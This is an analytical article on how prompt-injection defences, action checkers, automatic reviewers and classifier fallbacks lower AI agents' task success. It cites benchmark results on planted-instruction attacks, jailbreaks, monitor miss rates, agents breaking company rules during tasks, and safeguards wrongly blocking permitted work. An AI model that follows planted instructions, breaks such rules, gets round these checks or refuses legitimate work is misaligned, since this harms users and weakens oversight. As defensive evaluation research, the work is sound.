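AgentDojo, the benchmark that most of these designers use, has 97 tasks in banking, travel, Slack messaging and office work. Experimenters run the tasks without attacks to measure how much a design lowers task success, and again with planted instructions to measure how often attacks succeed. Most of the tasks are short. In one, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the request alone is enough to plan both steps (read the file, send the money).

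*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that CaMeL stopped every attack in its tests but greatly reduced task success. An agent using GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, completed 63.55% of tasks with no defence and no attack, and about 38% with CaMeL, a loss of about 25 points. Token use rose from 0.82 million to 6.09 million. These figures come from a paper that proposes a competing system, and a small model is likely to struggle to write a correct program for data it hasn't seen. But Ma and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with *DRIFT*, found that CaMeL reduced task success more than any other defence they tested on four of five models.

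DRIFT, the competing system, also plans in advance but allows the plan to change. A planner lists the expected tool calls and the arguments each should have. If a call departs from the list, a validator approves it when it only reads data. If it would change something or contact someone, a language model judges whether it fits the user's intent, and DRIFT asks the user about any call that doesn't. A third component removes suspicious instructions from the agent's memory.

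By adding the parts one at a time, Li, Liu and colleagues could see what a fixed plan costs on its own.

| Setup, GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo | Success without attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.6% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan | 43.2% | 2.1% |
| Plan that can change | 58.5% | 5.4% |
| Full DRIFT, with memory cleaning | 57.3% | 1.4% |

The fixed plan lowered task success by 20 points, and letting the plan change recovered three quarters of the loss. Only six of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan, so failing all six would have lowered success by just over six points. At least 14 points must therefore come from chance or from tasks that this planner got wrong even though they could be planned in advance. Boundary-Bench similarly found that a policy made some tasks impossible and others only harder.

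AgentCap's losses on AgentDojo were much smaller, as Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao report.

| Model | Change in success without attack | Attack success, off | Attack success, on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −3.1 points | 45.63% | 5.09% |
| GPT-5.4 | −7.2 points | 33.23% | 0% |

These losses amount to three and seven of the 97 tasks. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance could account for much of the difference between the two models. With attacks present, the success rate hardly changed, rising by 1.3 points for GPT-4o and falling by 0.6 for GPT-5.4, presumably because blocking an attack sometimes lets the agent complete the original task. AgentCap also adds little delay. Its checks are ordinary code, and each one the researchers timed took less than a fifth of a millisecond.

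AgentCap had an advantage over Progent and DRIFT because its designers wrote a policy by hand for each of AgentDojo's four areas, using the descriptions of the tools and of the users' tasks. They froze the policies before the test and included no rules aimed at particular attacks. Still, a policy written with knowledge of the tasks should block fewer of them than one that a language model writes from a single request.

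Estimates of how much Progent lowers task success vary widely. Shi and colleagues report that it cut attack success with GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0% while maintaining task success. Ma and colleagues found losses of up to 7 points. When Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran Progent's released software with GPT-4o, it completed 68.04% of tasks, about 13 points below their undefended agent. They attribute much of the loss to rules that allowed only the arguments the model had anticipated. Estimates for DRIFT also vary. Its designers measured a loss of 6 points with GPT-4o mini, while Ma and colleagues measured 18 with the same model on the same benchmark.

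### Tasks that need a new plan

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo makes designs that plan ahead look better than they are, because an agent can do well by sticking to its first plan. Their benchmark has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, all of which require the agent to change its plan along the way. Each task also contains at least one useful third-party instruction that the agent has to follow.

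In one scenario, a bank transfer of more than $500 triggers a message asking the user to verify the account with a code sent by email. To pay a $540 electricity bill, the agent must read the message, return to the inbox for the code, and submit it. The user never mentioned a code, so the agent learns about it only from text that a tool returned, which is also how a planted instruction would reach it.

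The losses were severe, both for GPT-4o and for newer models. The table gives task success without attacks.

| Restriction | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 61.7% | 65.0% | 71.7% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 15.0% | 23.3% | 16.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 1.7% | 10.0% | 28.3% |

Tool Filter is the simplest of the four. Before the agent starts, a language model picks the tools that the request seems to need and removes the rest. In the DRIFT paper's tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini, Tool Filter used 40% fewer tokens than no defence, since the agent had fewer tool descriptions to read, and completed slightly more tasks when attacks were present. On AgentDyn, the same model's task success fell from 46.7% to 6.7% because Tool Filter removed tools that the agent needed later. For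 example, the tool for submitting a verification code looks irrelevant to a request about an electricity bill, but the agent needs it to finish the task.

CaMeL fails for a related reason. Its program can fetch a verification code only if the planner included that step in advance, and the bank's message can't add it. A planner could include a branch for verification, but it would need to do the same for every such obstacle in advance, and AgentDyn's tasks average seven steps.

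Progent can change its rules, so its poor results are more surprising. Li, Wen and colleagues found that it struggled to assign the right permissions when there were many tools, and that its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost everything useful. The published design would make this more likely, because Progent can narrow permissions automatically, even by mistake, but needs approval to restore them. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fit this account. Progent reduced the model's success rate from 55% to zero in the shopping tasks, which are the longest and offer the most tools, and from 70% to 25% in the software tasks.

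DRIFT kept the most task success with GPT-4o because its validator can approve unplanned calls, though it still checks them against the initial plan and the user's original request. It's unclear why GPT-5.1 went from completing 37 tasks to only one with DRIFT. With a weaker model, Qwen3 235B, DRIFT raised success from 23.3% to 36.7%, perhaps because the list of expected steps gave a useful outline to a model that had trouble planning.

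The newer models also needed less protection, at least against AgentDyn's default attack. With no defence, it succeeded in 37.8% of cases against GPT-4o but only 0.9% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Progent and DRIFT each lowered the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.2%, but each also reduced its task success by more than 40 points. The added protection would not justify that loss if the default attack were the only threat, but this attack is a well-known template that developers have probably trained their models to resist, and the injections in the tests by Zhang and colleagues succeeded against GPT-5 most of the time.

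### Was the comparison fair?

Agents in AgentDyn often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, for example before using a verification code. These runs failed because no user was there to answer. Li, Wen and colleagues therefore told every agent to "complete all tasks automatically without requesting user confirmation." This instruction makes the undefended agent look better by removing one of the main reasons it would stop, although many bank customers would prefer an agent that asks for confirmation.

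It also leaves out the user, on whom some of the designs depend. DRIFT is supposed to ask the user about an unplanned call that doesn't seem to fit the request, but the DRIFT paper's own tests count every such question as a refusal. Progent is supposed to seek approval before expanding an agent's permissions. In the Progent paper's own AgentDojo tests, only 6% of rule changes were expansions, and human review reduced attack success to zero. On tasks full of surprises, a cooperative user could probably help some of the failed runs succeed, but would be interrupted more often. A user couldn't help CaMeL or Tool Filter so easily, because approving a step has no effect if CaMeL's program doesn't include it or Tool Filter has removed the tool it needs.

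There are other reasons to be cautious about the exact figures. Hao Li is first author of both AgentDyn and DRIFT, and DRIFT comes out ahead with GPT-4o in AgentDyn's tests. However, the appendix reports DRIFT's collapse with GPT-5.1, which an author trying to promote DRIFT might have left out. AgentDyn also cites Progent under an earlier title, so the tests may have used a version without the current approval system. CaMeL's score depends partly on the policies that someone has to write for each new tool, although better policies wouldn't add a missing step.

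Wang, Liu and colleagues, a separate group in Munich, have since repeated much of the experiment. In *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), they ran the same 60 tasks with GPT-4o mini and with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a newer open model.

| Restriction | GPT-4o mini, tasks completed | Qwen3.5, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 of 60 | 41 of 60 |
| Tool Filter | 3 | 1 |
| CaMeL | 0 | 0 |
| Progent | 3 | 4 |
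| DRIFT | 9 | 0 |

CaMeL completed 13 of 28 cases in a separate set of validation runs, so its zeros weren't simply caused by software failing to start. The Progent figures are harder to trust. With Qwen3.5, planted instructions succeeded in 510 of 560 cases under Progent, compared with 180 with no defence. Rules that can only block calls shouldn't nearly triple successful attacks, so the group may not have run Progent as its designers intended.

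The DRIFT paper now includes results on AgentDyn and concedes that every defence tested, including DRIFT, performs poorly. The revised Progent paper doesn't discuss AgentDyn. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* accepts the criticism underlying AgentDyn and argues that agents in changing environments need to revise both their plans and their policies. This is hard to do without letting an attacker control the revisions.

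*Kaer* (2026), a design for multi-agent systems, starts with a minimal plan and changes it only when a step fails. The agent that hit the problem must report it by choosing from a list of failure conditions that the developers fixed before deployment, because a free-text explanation might contain a planted instruction. In the case of the electricity bill, the agent might report "verification required", and the planner could add the steps for fetching a code without reading the bank's message. This should help with obstacles that the developers anticipated.

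### How much the choice of tasks matters

An employer choosing between these designs needs to know how often its own tasks will require an agent to replan. With GPT-4o mini, DRIFT lost 6.3 points on AgentDojo, according to DRIFT's designers, and 28.3 points on AgentDyn. If a tenth of an employer's tasks resembled AgentDyn's and the rest resembled AgentDojo's, the expected loss would be about 8.5 points. With an even split, it would be about 17. Neither benchmark shows what proportion to expect, because AgentDyn's tasks were chosen to require replanning and most of AgentDojo's are short tasks that don't.

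Besides requiring more replanning, AgentDyn's tasks take twice as many steps on average as AgentDojo's (7.1 against 3.5) and offer 33 tools instead of 20. Longer tasks give any restriction more chances to block something important. DRIFT reports that even on AgentDojo, success under a fixed plan dropped sharply once a task needed three or more steps. Isolating the effect of replanning would require comparing tasks of equal length that use the same tools, with and without a surprise in the middle.

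Designers can also fit a restriction to the tasks. Wang and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite an agent's harness, keeping versions that blocked more attacks without losing too much task success. With GPT-4o mini, the version they selected completed 28 of AgentDyn's 60 tasks, one more than the original harness, and cut successful attacks from 282 to 17 out of 560. With Qwen3.5, it completed 39 tasks instead of 41. Strong protection on AgentDyn therefore doesn't have to reduce task success much. But the search scored its candidates on AgentDyn itself, and the Qwen3.5 test used the same tasks, so neither result shows how the harness would perform on other tasks. Tool Filter also seemed to reduce task success very little until it was tested on different tasks.

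## A checker that blocks actions before they run

The permission systems tested on AgentDojo rely mostly on plans or rules about which tools a task needs. A checker can instead judge each action as the agent proposes it, using the conversation so far. The action runs if the checker accepts it. Otherwise, the checker gives the agent a reason, and the agent tries something else. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) call this a block-and-revise loop in *The Verifier Tax*.

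In one task, an airline's agent proposed changing a customer's flights before confirming who the customer was. The checker rejected the change and named the rule it would break. The agent then asked for either a passport number or an email address and ZIP code, confirmed the customer's identity and made the change.

The loop doesn't always go so well. Apart from false denials, a checker can correctly block a forbidden action and leave the agent unable to find a permitted way to finish. (Control protocols use similar checkers against possibly hostile models, but the agents here are at worst careless.)

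### The Verifier Tax

Sah and colleagues tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer and can read and change a company's database. They ran each model in three designs on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, three times per task, for a total of 2,970 episodes. In the plain design, every action the model proposes runs immediately. Triad adds a planner, which chooses the next step, and a checker, which looks for general mistakes such as skipping an identity check. Triad-Safety also gives the checker the company's rules. In all three designs, the agent's instructions include those rules.

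An episode succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. The agent may still have broken a rule on the way, so the study splits success in two. Let Rᵢ be 1 if episode i succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let Vᵢ be 1 if the agent breaks at least one rule during the episode and 0 if it breaks none. Over n episodes,

success rate = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ

safe success rate = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ(1 − Vᵢ)

unsafe success rate = success rate − safe success rate

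After the runs, a script searched the logs for three broad kinds of violation: acting before verifying the customer's identity, making an irreversible change without the customer's explicit consent, and using data the agent had not obtained from the company's systems.

The table compares the plain design with Triad-Safety.

| Model and tasks | Success, plain | Success, checked | Safe success, plain | Safe success, checked | Tokens, checked vs plain |
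|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8× |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.6× |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 2.2× |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.0× |

Overall success barely changed. The rise from 22.7% to 23.3% is 35 successful episodes instead of 34, out of 150. The largest fall, for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, is five episodes and could easily be chance. Triad, whose checker didn't have the company's rules, gave similar results, including the study's highest safe success rate, 5.3%.

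The agents finished about as many tasks as before but used 2.0 to 2.8 times the tokens, so each finished task cost two to three times as much. Some of the increase comes from the planner that both Triad designs also run at every turn. A checker on its own would cost less.

So the "tax" in these experiments is extra spending. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, lists the finding as one in which enforcement reduces safe success. But safe success was at least as high with a checker as without one for both models and both kinds of task, though it was very low in every case.

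### Why catching violations produced so few safe successes

Sah and colleagues report that the checker intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but safe success stayed near or below 5%. Blocking a violation does not complete the task, and GPT-OSS-20B completed only about a fifth of its tasks with or without supervision. If a checker had removed every violation and changed nothing else, safe success could have risen to at most about 20%.

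A single missed violation also spoils an episode. If an agent attempts ten violations during one task and the checker has a 94% chance of catching each, the chance that it catches all ten is only 54%.

The 94% figure can't cover every violation that the later audit counted, either. Of GPT-OSS-20B's 345 retail episodes under Triad-Safety, about 74 succeeded, and 72 of those contained a violation. The checker intervened in only 157 of the 345 episodes, and at the reported recovery rate, about 27 of those succeeded. So at least 45 of the successes with violations must have come from episodes in which the checker blocked nothing.

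Most of this model's retail violations involved data without a proper source. A checker that reads only the proposed action will struggle to notice these, because a customer number looks the same whether the agent retrieved it or made it up. Sah and colleagues suggest having ordinary software confirm that each identifier appeared in an earlier tool result. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that could support such a rule. It records which messages and tool results may have influenced an action and applies fixed rules to that record.

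Sah and colleagues mostly blame the agents' inability to recover from a rejection. They report recovery rates from 21% down to nearly zero, counting an episode as recovered if it succeeded despite at least one block. These rates are much weaker evidence for that explanation than they appear, because agents often failed even when nothing went wrong. Across both checked designs, agents succeeded in 21.3% of episodes without any rejection or tool error, and in 18.7% of those with a rejection but no tool error. The difference is under three points, and harder tasks may have drawn more rejections. Success was lower in episodes with a tool error but no rejection, at 13.1%, and lowest in episodes with both, at 7.7%. The near-zero recovery rate is GPT-OSS-20B's retail figure for safety rejections, which is based on three cases.

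### How far the result carries

If the checker in the experiment rejected three proposals in a row, the third ran anyway so that the episode could continue. This had little effect on the results. It happened in 28 episodes, one of which succeeded, and counting all 28 as failures changes only one success rate, by 0.3 points. Over 95% of rejections were isolated.

The choice of models matters more. An agent that fails four tasks out of five has few successes for a checker to prevent. A stronger agent has more, but it may also be better at finding a permitted way to finish the task after a block. The same model was also used as both agent and checker, so the checker probably missed some of the same problems as the agent.

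GPT-OSS-20B completed about 21% of retail tasks in the main experiment but 3.2% in a separate test of longer conversations, even with the same limit of 15 turns. Sah and colleagues attribute the difference to randomness in the simulated customer and advise against comparing the two results. Chance alone seems unlikely to produce a sixfold difference, so something else may have changed between the runs.

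Dantas and colleagues found no independent replication of the study's figures. They rate the certainty of the finding "Very Low", which in their grading system means further studies would probably produce substantially different numbers. They also suggest that a rejection puts an agent in a situation its training rarely covered, where one mistake leads to another. None of the studies they reviewed tested this, and the three-point difference above gives it little support.

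Task success improved, however, in tests with stronger models and more helpful checkers. The survey describes Agent-C, which replaces a forbidden tool call with a permitted one instead of only blocking it. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%.

A checker can raise success on this sort of benchmark partly because the correct outcome is often to refuse the customer's request. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which tests a checker that returns a remedy with each rejection, classifies the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench's successor as 26 that require an action and 24 that require a refusal. On a refusal task, blocking the forbidden change can turn a failure into a pass. Coding benchmarks have few such tasks, so a checker's effect on airline tasks is a poor guide to its effect on programming.

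*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a verified plan to fall back on. Before the agent acts, a language model writes a plan made up of tool calls and conditions, and a verifier tries to prove that every path through it obeys the rules. In one example, a plan for cancelling a reservation checks that the booking is less than 24 hours old but not whether the customer has already flown any of the flights. The verifier rejects that plan before the agent takes any action. During the task, a monitor still blocks forbidden calls, and the agent can look at the plan's remaining steps to find another way forward.

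On 207 tasks from three benchmarks, Soteria completed an average of 1.7 times as many tasks as the best competing design, with gains of 4.7 to 43.9 points depending on the model and benchmark. It also had no violations, but this was nearly guaranteed because the monitor enforces the same rules the experiment uses to count violations. The gain in success is more informative, although a good plan would help an agent even if none of its actions were blocked. Someone also has to validate the formal rules by hand for each kind of business.

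### Harmless actions that get blocked

A checker can correctly block an action that the task needs. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) gives an example in which an airline agent had to upgrade a basic-economy ticket and then change its flights. The agent requested the flight change first, and the checker refused, as the policy required. The agent could fix this just by upgrading the ticket first. A false denial may have no such fix, because the agent has made no mistake to correct.

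Something other than the checker can cause a false denial. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a design in which separate components propose, approve, execute and audit each action. The design denied 6 of 54 harmless actions, or 11.1%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 22%. The raw count was 11 denials, or 20.4%, but five of them came from a simulation that wrongly treated reads as writes. The approving component rejected no harmless actions. All six denials came from the sandbox beneath it, which allowed writes to fewer folders than the approver did.

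In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both false denials, as a share of tasks, and accuracy, as the share of tool calls and arguments that match the reference answer. They compared an undefended agent with IsolateGPT and their own system, SEAgent. IsolateGPT gives each tool to a separate language model and has a central model plan the work. SEAgent labels tools by properties such as sensitivity and applies fixed rules to the information passing between them.

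| Tools needed | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, IsolateGPT | Accuracy, SEAgent | False denials, IsolateGPT | False denials, SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.33% | 53.95% | 74.73% | 5.26% | 0% |
| Two | 79.27% | 37.32% | 71.34% | 18.31% | 0% |
| Three or more | 63.43% | 37.25% | 67.91% | 5.88% | 5.13% |

The false-denial rate is a poor measure of how much a checker reduces task success. IsolateGPT wrongly flagged 18.31% of two-tool tasks, but its accuracy on them fell by 42 points, so most of the loss must have another cause, perhaps splitting one job among several models. SEAgent had no false denials on those tasks, and its accuracy still fell by eight points.

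SEAgent's 5.13% amounts to two tasks. In both, the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. SEAgent blocked these actions under a rule against letting unverified outside text lead to sensitive actions. Ji and colleagues say that labelling Wikipedia as trusted would have prevented both denials. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the change would also remove some protection.

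### Automatic reviewers in Claude Code and Codex

A coding agent may take hundreds of actions in a session, so even a rare error can add up. If a checker wrongly blocks a share p of harmless actions, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false denial in n harmless actions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads and edits inside the project run without review, while a two-stage classifier checks riskier actions such as shell commands and web requests. The first stage, a fast filter tuned to err towards blocking, flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. A slower second stage rechecked the flagged actions and reduced the false-denial rate to 0.4%. By the formula above, an agent taking 100 harmless actions would have a 33% chance of at least one false denial at 0.4%,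 and would be almost certain to have one at 8.5%. The second stage also allowed more of the dangerous actions, raising the miss rate on 52 real examples from 6.6% to 17%.

The effect of a false denial depends on how the system handles it. Claude Code gives the agent the reason for the denial and tells it to look for a safer path without trying to get around the block. Anthropic says that a false denial therefore means one retry, and that the agent usually finds an alternative. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. If the agent is running unattended, the process ends instead, so a few false denials in a row could make the whole task fail.

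OpenAI's reviewer for Codex checks only actions that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer route after four denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

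Some of the seven denials may have been correct. The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had also approved. If all those requests were harmless, it wrongly denied 0.9% of the actions it reviewed, or about 0.07% of all actions. But Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests, and that only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers in an experiment rejected a clearly dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. OpenAI's reviewer was therefore probably right in some of the cases where it disagreed with users.

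Denials are more common when counted by session. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* cites a customer whose team found at least one denial in roughly 10% of its sessions since mid-May 2026. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work", but the count includes both justified and mistaken denials. It suggests that no more than about a tenth of that team's sessions contained a mistaken denial.

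None of these figures measures how task success changes when a company adds a reviewer to an otherwise unrestricted agent. Both companies mainly compare their reviewers with manual approval, which is much more disruptive. In OpenAI's example, manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three. Anthropic reports that auto mode users among its team and enterprise customers ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), although developers who adopt it may have been more productive to begin with. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks turned off, which is a riskier way to avoid interruptions.

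## Handing flagged requests to a weaker model

When a checker rejects an action, the agent has to try another approach, but after a fallback, a less capable model tries to continue the task. Anthropic's Claude Fable models offer the best evidence of how much this lowers task success, because the company also supplies the same models to vetted organisations, under the name Claude Mythos, with some safeguards lifted.

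### Which requests change models

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that screen each request. Anthropic designed them to redirect any request to Opus 4.8 if it concerned cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. The biology classifier flagged almost all requests about biology. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

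Anthropic also wanted to avoid helping other companies build frontier language models. At first, it altered Fable 5's capabilities during requests for such help without telling the user. By June 11, it had replaced these hidden changes with a visible switch to an Opus model, according to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.

The treatment of each subject has changed since, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes.

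| Flagged subject | Fable 5 at launch | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology and chemistry | Opus 4.8 answers most requests | Opus 5 answers many dual-use requests, such as virology |
| Building frontier language models | Hidden weakening, soon replaced by Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 answers |
| Copying the model | Opus 4.8 answers | Attempts to extract its reasoning are blocked, with no fallback |

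Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, after a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the version restored on July 1 had a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak in over 99% of cases. In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier, which reduced fallbacks on biology requests by about 85% in its tests. Users can now ask Fable to interpret lab results, for example, but Anthropic still doesn't recommend it for professional drug development.

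Fable 5.1, released in September, lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, because the company kept a wider safety margin for a model that is better at cyberattacks. Fable 5.2 followed on November 9, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes Fable and Mythos as one underlying model with different safeguards.

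Anthropic now uses fallbacks for its Opus models too. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, flagged biology requests to Opus 5.5 go to Opus 5, and offensive cybersecurity requests may go to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 has no biology fallback because Anthropic judges it less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that worry the company most.

In Anthropic's apps, including Claude Code, users see a notice of the switch and a label showing which model answered. The conversation stays on the Opus model until the user switches back, and the original request may trigger the classifier again if it is still in the conversation. Developers who use the model through Anthropic's API must set up a fallback themselves. Otherwise, a flagged request returns no answer, and an agent that needs the answer may stop.

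An agent can also trigger a fallback when its user asks for nothing sensitive, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results. For example, an agent asked to tidy up a software project might fall back to the weaker model because one folder contains exploit code.

### Why the reported rates differ

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent evaluators saw far more fallbacks than Anthropic's launch figure of under 5% of sessions suggests.

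| Where Fable 5 was used | Share flagged or handed over |
|---|---|
| Ordinary use, from Anthropic's early data | Under 5% of sessions |
| Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a set of ten tests | About 8% of tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Anthropic's runs | 20.9% of trials |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Boundary-Bench runs | 27.6% of trials and 29.9% of requests |
| Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agent tasks | About 35% of tasks |
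| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

These figures can all be right, partly because they count different things. Suppose 96 people each have a session of 10 requests, and four agents each have a session of 200. If a classifier flags each agent at its 51st request and Opus answers that request and all later ones, 4% of sessions involve a fallback, but Opus answers 600 of the 1,760 requests, or 34%.

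Longer sessions also give the classifiers more chances to flag something. *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* makes this point by comparing a chat session, which may contain little more than one request, with an agent's eight-hour job. If flags occurred at random and a session of five requests had a 5% chance of a fallback, a session of 200 requests would have an 87% chance.

Flagged requests tend to cluster in certain trials, though. In the Boundary-Bench runs, Davidovich and colleagues found that Fable 5 completed 72.4% of trials without Opus 4.8, even though each trial could involve many requests. Opus handled 12.9% of trials entirely, and the remaining 14.7% used both models. The trials that used Opus must have had more requests than average, because they made up 27.6% of trials but contained at least 29.9% of requests.

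Subject matter explains much of the rest. Terminal-Bench includes a protein design task and a cryptanalysis task, though most people never ask a chatbot to break a cipher. Most of the fallbacks in Artificial Analysis' tests came from science questions. In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program from its compiled form. Attackers can use the same skill, and Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers block all tasks of this kind. The same model could therefore have very different fallback rates on a biology benchmark and an accounting benchmark.

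The two sets of Terminal-Bench runs differed by almost seven points on the same tasks. Davidovich and colleagues used the Claude Code harness, while Anthropic used mini-SWE-agent. The Boundary-Bench runs probably also came after Anthropic introduced its July classifier, which the company expected to flag more harmless coding requests.

All the rates in the table predate the narrower biology classifier. The later reductions aren't enough to work out the current overall rate, because an 85% cut in biology fallbacks could be a large or small share of all fallbacks. A company would get a better estimate of its own rate by counting the switches in its logs. Claude Code records them as separate events and leaves the text of the answers unchanged, so evaluators who looked only at the answers could miss them.

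### How much success a fallback should cost

Let *f* be the share of tasks handed to the weaker model, *s* the stronger model's success rate and *w* the weaker model's. A simple estimate of success with the fallback is

expected success = (1 − f) × s + f × w

and the estimated loss is f × (s − w). Suppose the stronger model passes 80% of tasks, the weaker one passes 60%, and classifiers hand over 10%. Expected success is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 78%, a loss of two points.

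This estimate assumes that the flagged tasks are like the others. In the invented example below, the two models have the same overall success rates as before, but the weaker one does especially badly on the flagged tasks.

| Setup | Passes on 90 ordinary tasks | Passes on 10 flagged tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model alone | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Weaker model alone | 58 | 2 | 60 |
| Stronger model with fallback | 72 | 2 | 74 |

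The loss is now six points. If the weaker model had passed eight of the flagged tasks, there would have been no loss at all. The two models' average success rates are therefore not enough. The calculation needs their success rates on the flagged tasks:

loss = f × (stronger model's success on flagged tasks − success on them after the handover)

There is reason to expect a larger loss for Fable than the averages suggest. Anthropic built the classifiers around subjects in which the new model's abilities seemed dangerous, and the model tends to be well ahead of older ones in those subjects. For instance, Mythos 5 scored far above Opus 4.8 in exploit development. A false positive may cause a smaller loss, because a harmless question, such as one about blood tests, doesn't need the skills that the classifier is meant to restrict.

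If the model changes partway through a task, the weaker model may benefit from work the stronger one has already done, or it may inherit a plan it can't carry out. It also matters whether *f* counts requests or tasks. Suppose every task takes ten requests, one of which the weaker model can never handle. If the classifier hands over only that request each time, *f* is 10% when measured by requests, and the simple formula predicts 78% success, even though every task fails.

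Anthropic's Terminal-Bench results provide a test of the formula. Mythos 5 passed 88.0% of trials and Opus 4.8 passed 82.7%. With 20.9% of trials falling back, the formula predicts that Fable 5 would pass 86.9%, but Fable 5 passed only 84.3%. The formula would give that score only if about 70% of trials fell back.

If Fable 5 did as well as Mythos 5 on the trials without a fallback, the entire loss came from the trials with one. The success rate on those trials would then be about 18 points lower than with Mythos 5, more than three times the average difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. Some of this may be chance, since Anthropic ran each task only five times. But the result is also consistent with flagged tasks depending unusually heavily on the stronger model, or with the switch partway through itself lowering the success rate.

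The fallback model may also refuse the request. In the Boundary-Bench protein task, Fable 5's classifiers sent every request to Opus 4.8, which refused them. All the Claude models in the study refused that task, so switching between them could not help.

In Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those in which Opus 4.8 took over some or all of the work. Opus 4.8 by itself passed 15.8% of the full set. The rate on diverted tasks may be higher than this because those tasks were easier for Opus than the rest, or because Fable did useful work before the switch. The overall pass rate of 22.0% implies that only about 15% of tasks were diverted, which is hard to reconcile with the reported 35%. Until someone explains the discrepancy, these figures are a poor basis for estimating how much the handoff lowers task success.

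### What the paired scores show

Outside evaluators could not directly measure how much Fable 5's safeguards reduce its usefulness, because they had no access to Mythos 5. Anthropic can run both versions and has published several pairs of scores in its system card and on its *Claude Fable 5.2* product page.

| Benchmark | Mythos | Fable | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified, using a computer through its screen (version 5) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 |
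| SWE-bench Pro, fixing software (version 5) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 0.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software (version 5) | 95.5% | 95.0% | 0.5 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science, research tasks (version 5.2) | 75.3% | 74.6% | 0.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line work (version 5) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 3.7 |

The losses are small outside Terminal-Bench. For version 5.1, the blogger paddo (2026) reports a gap of 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, which he attributes to cybersecurity safeguards interrupting tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Fewer false positives did not necessarily mean a smaller loss, although a direct comparison with version 5 would require the same tasks and settings. The loss from each handover also grows if the stronger model improves while the fallback model stays the same.

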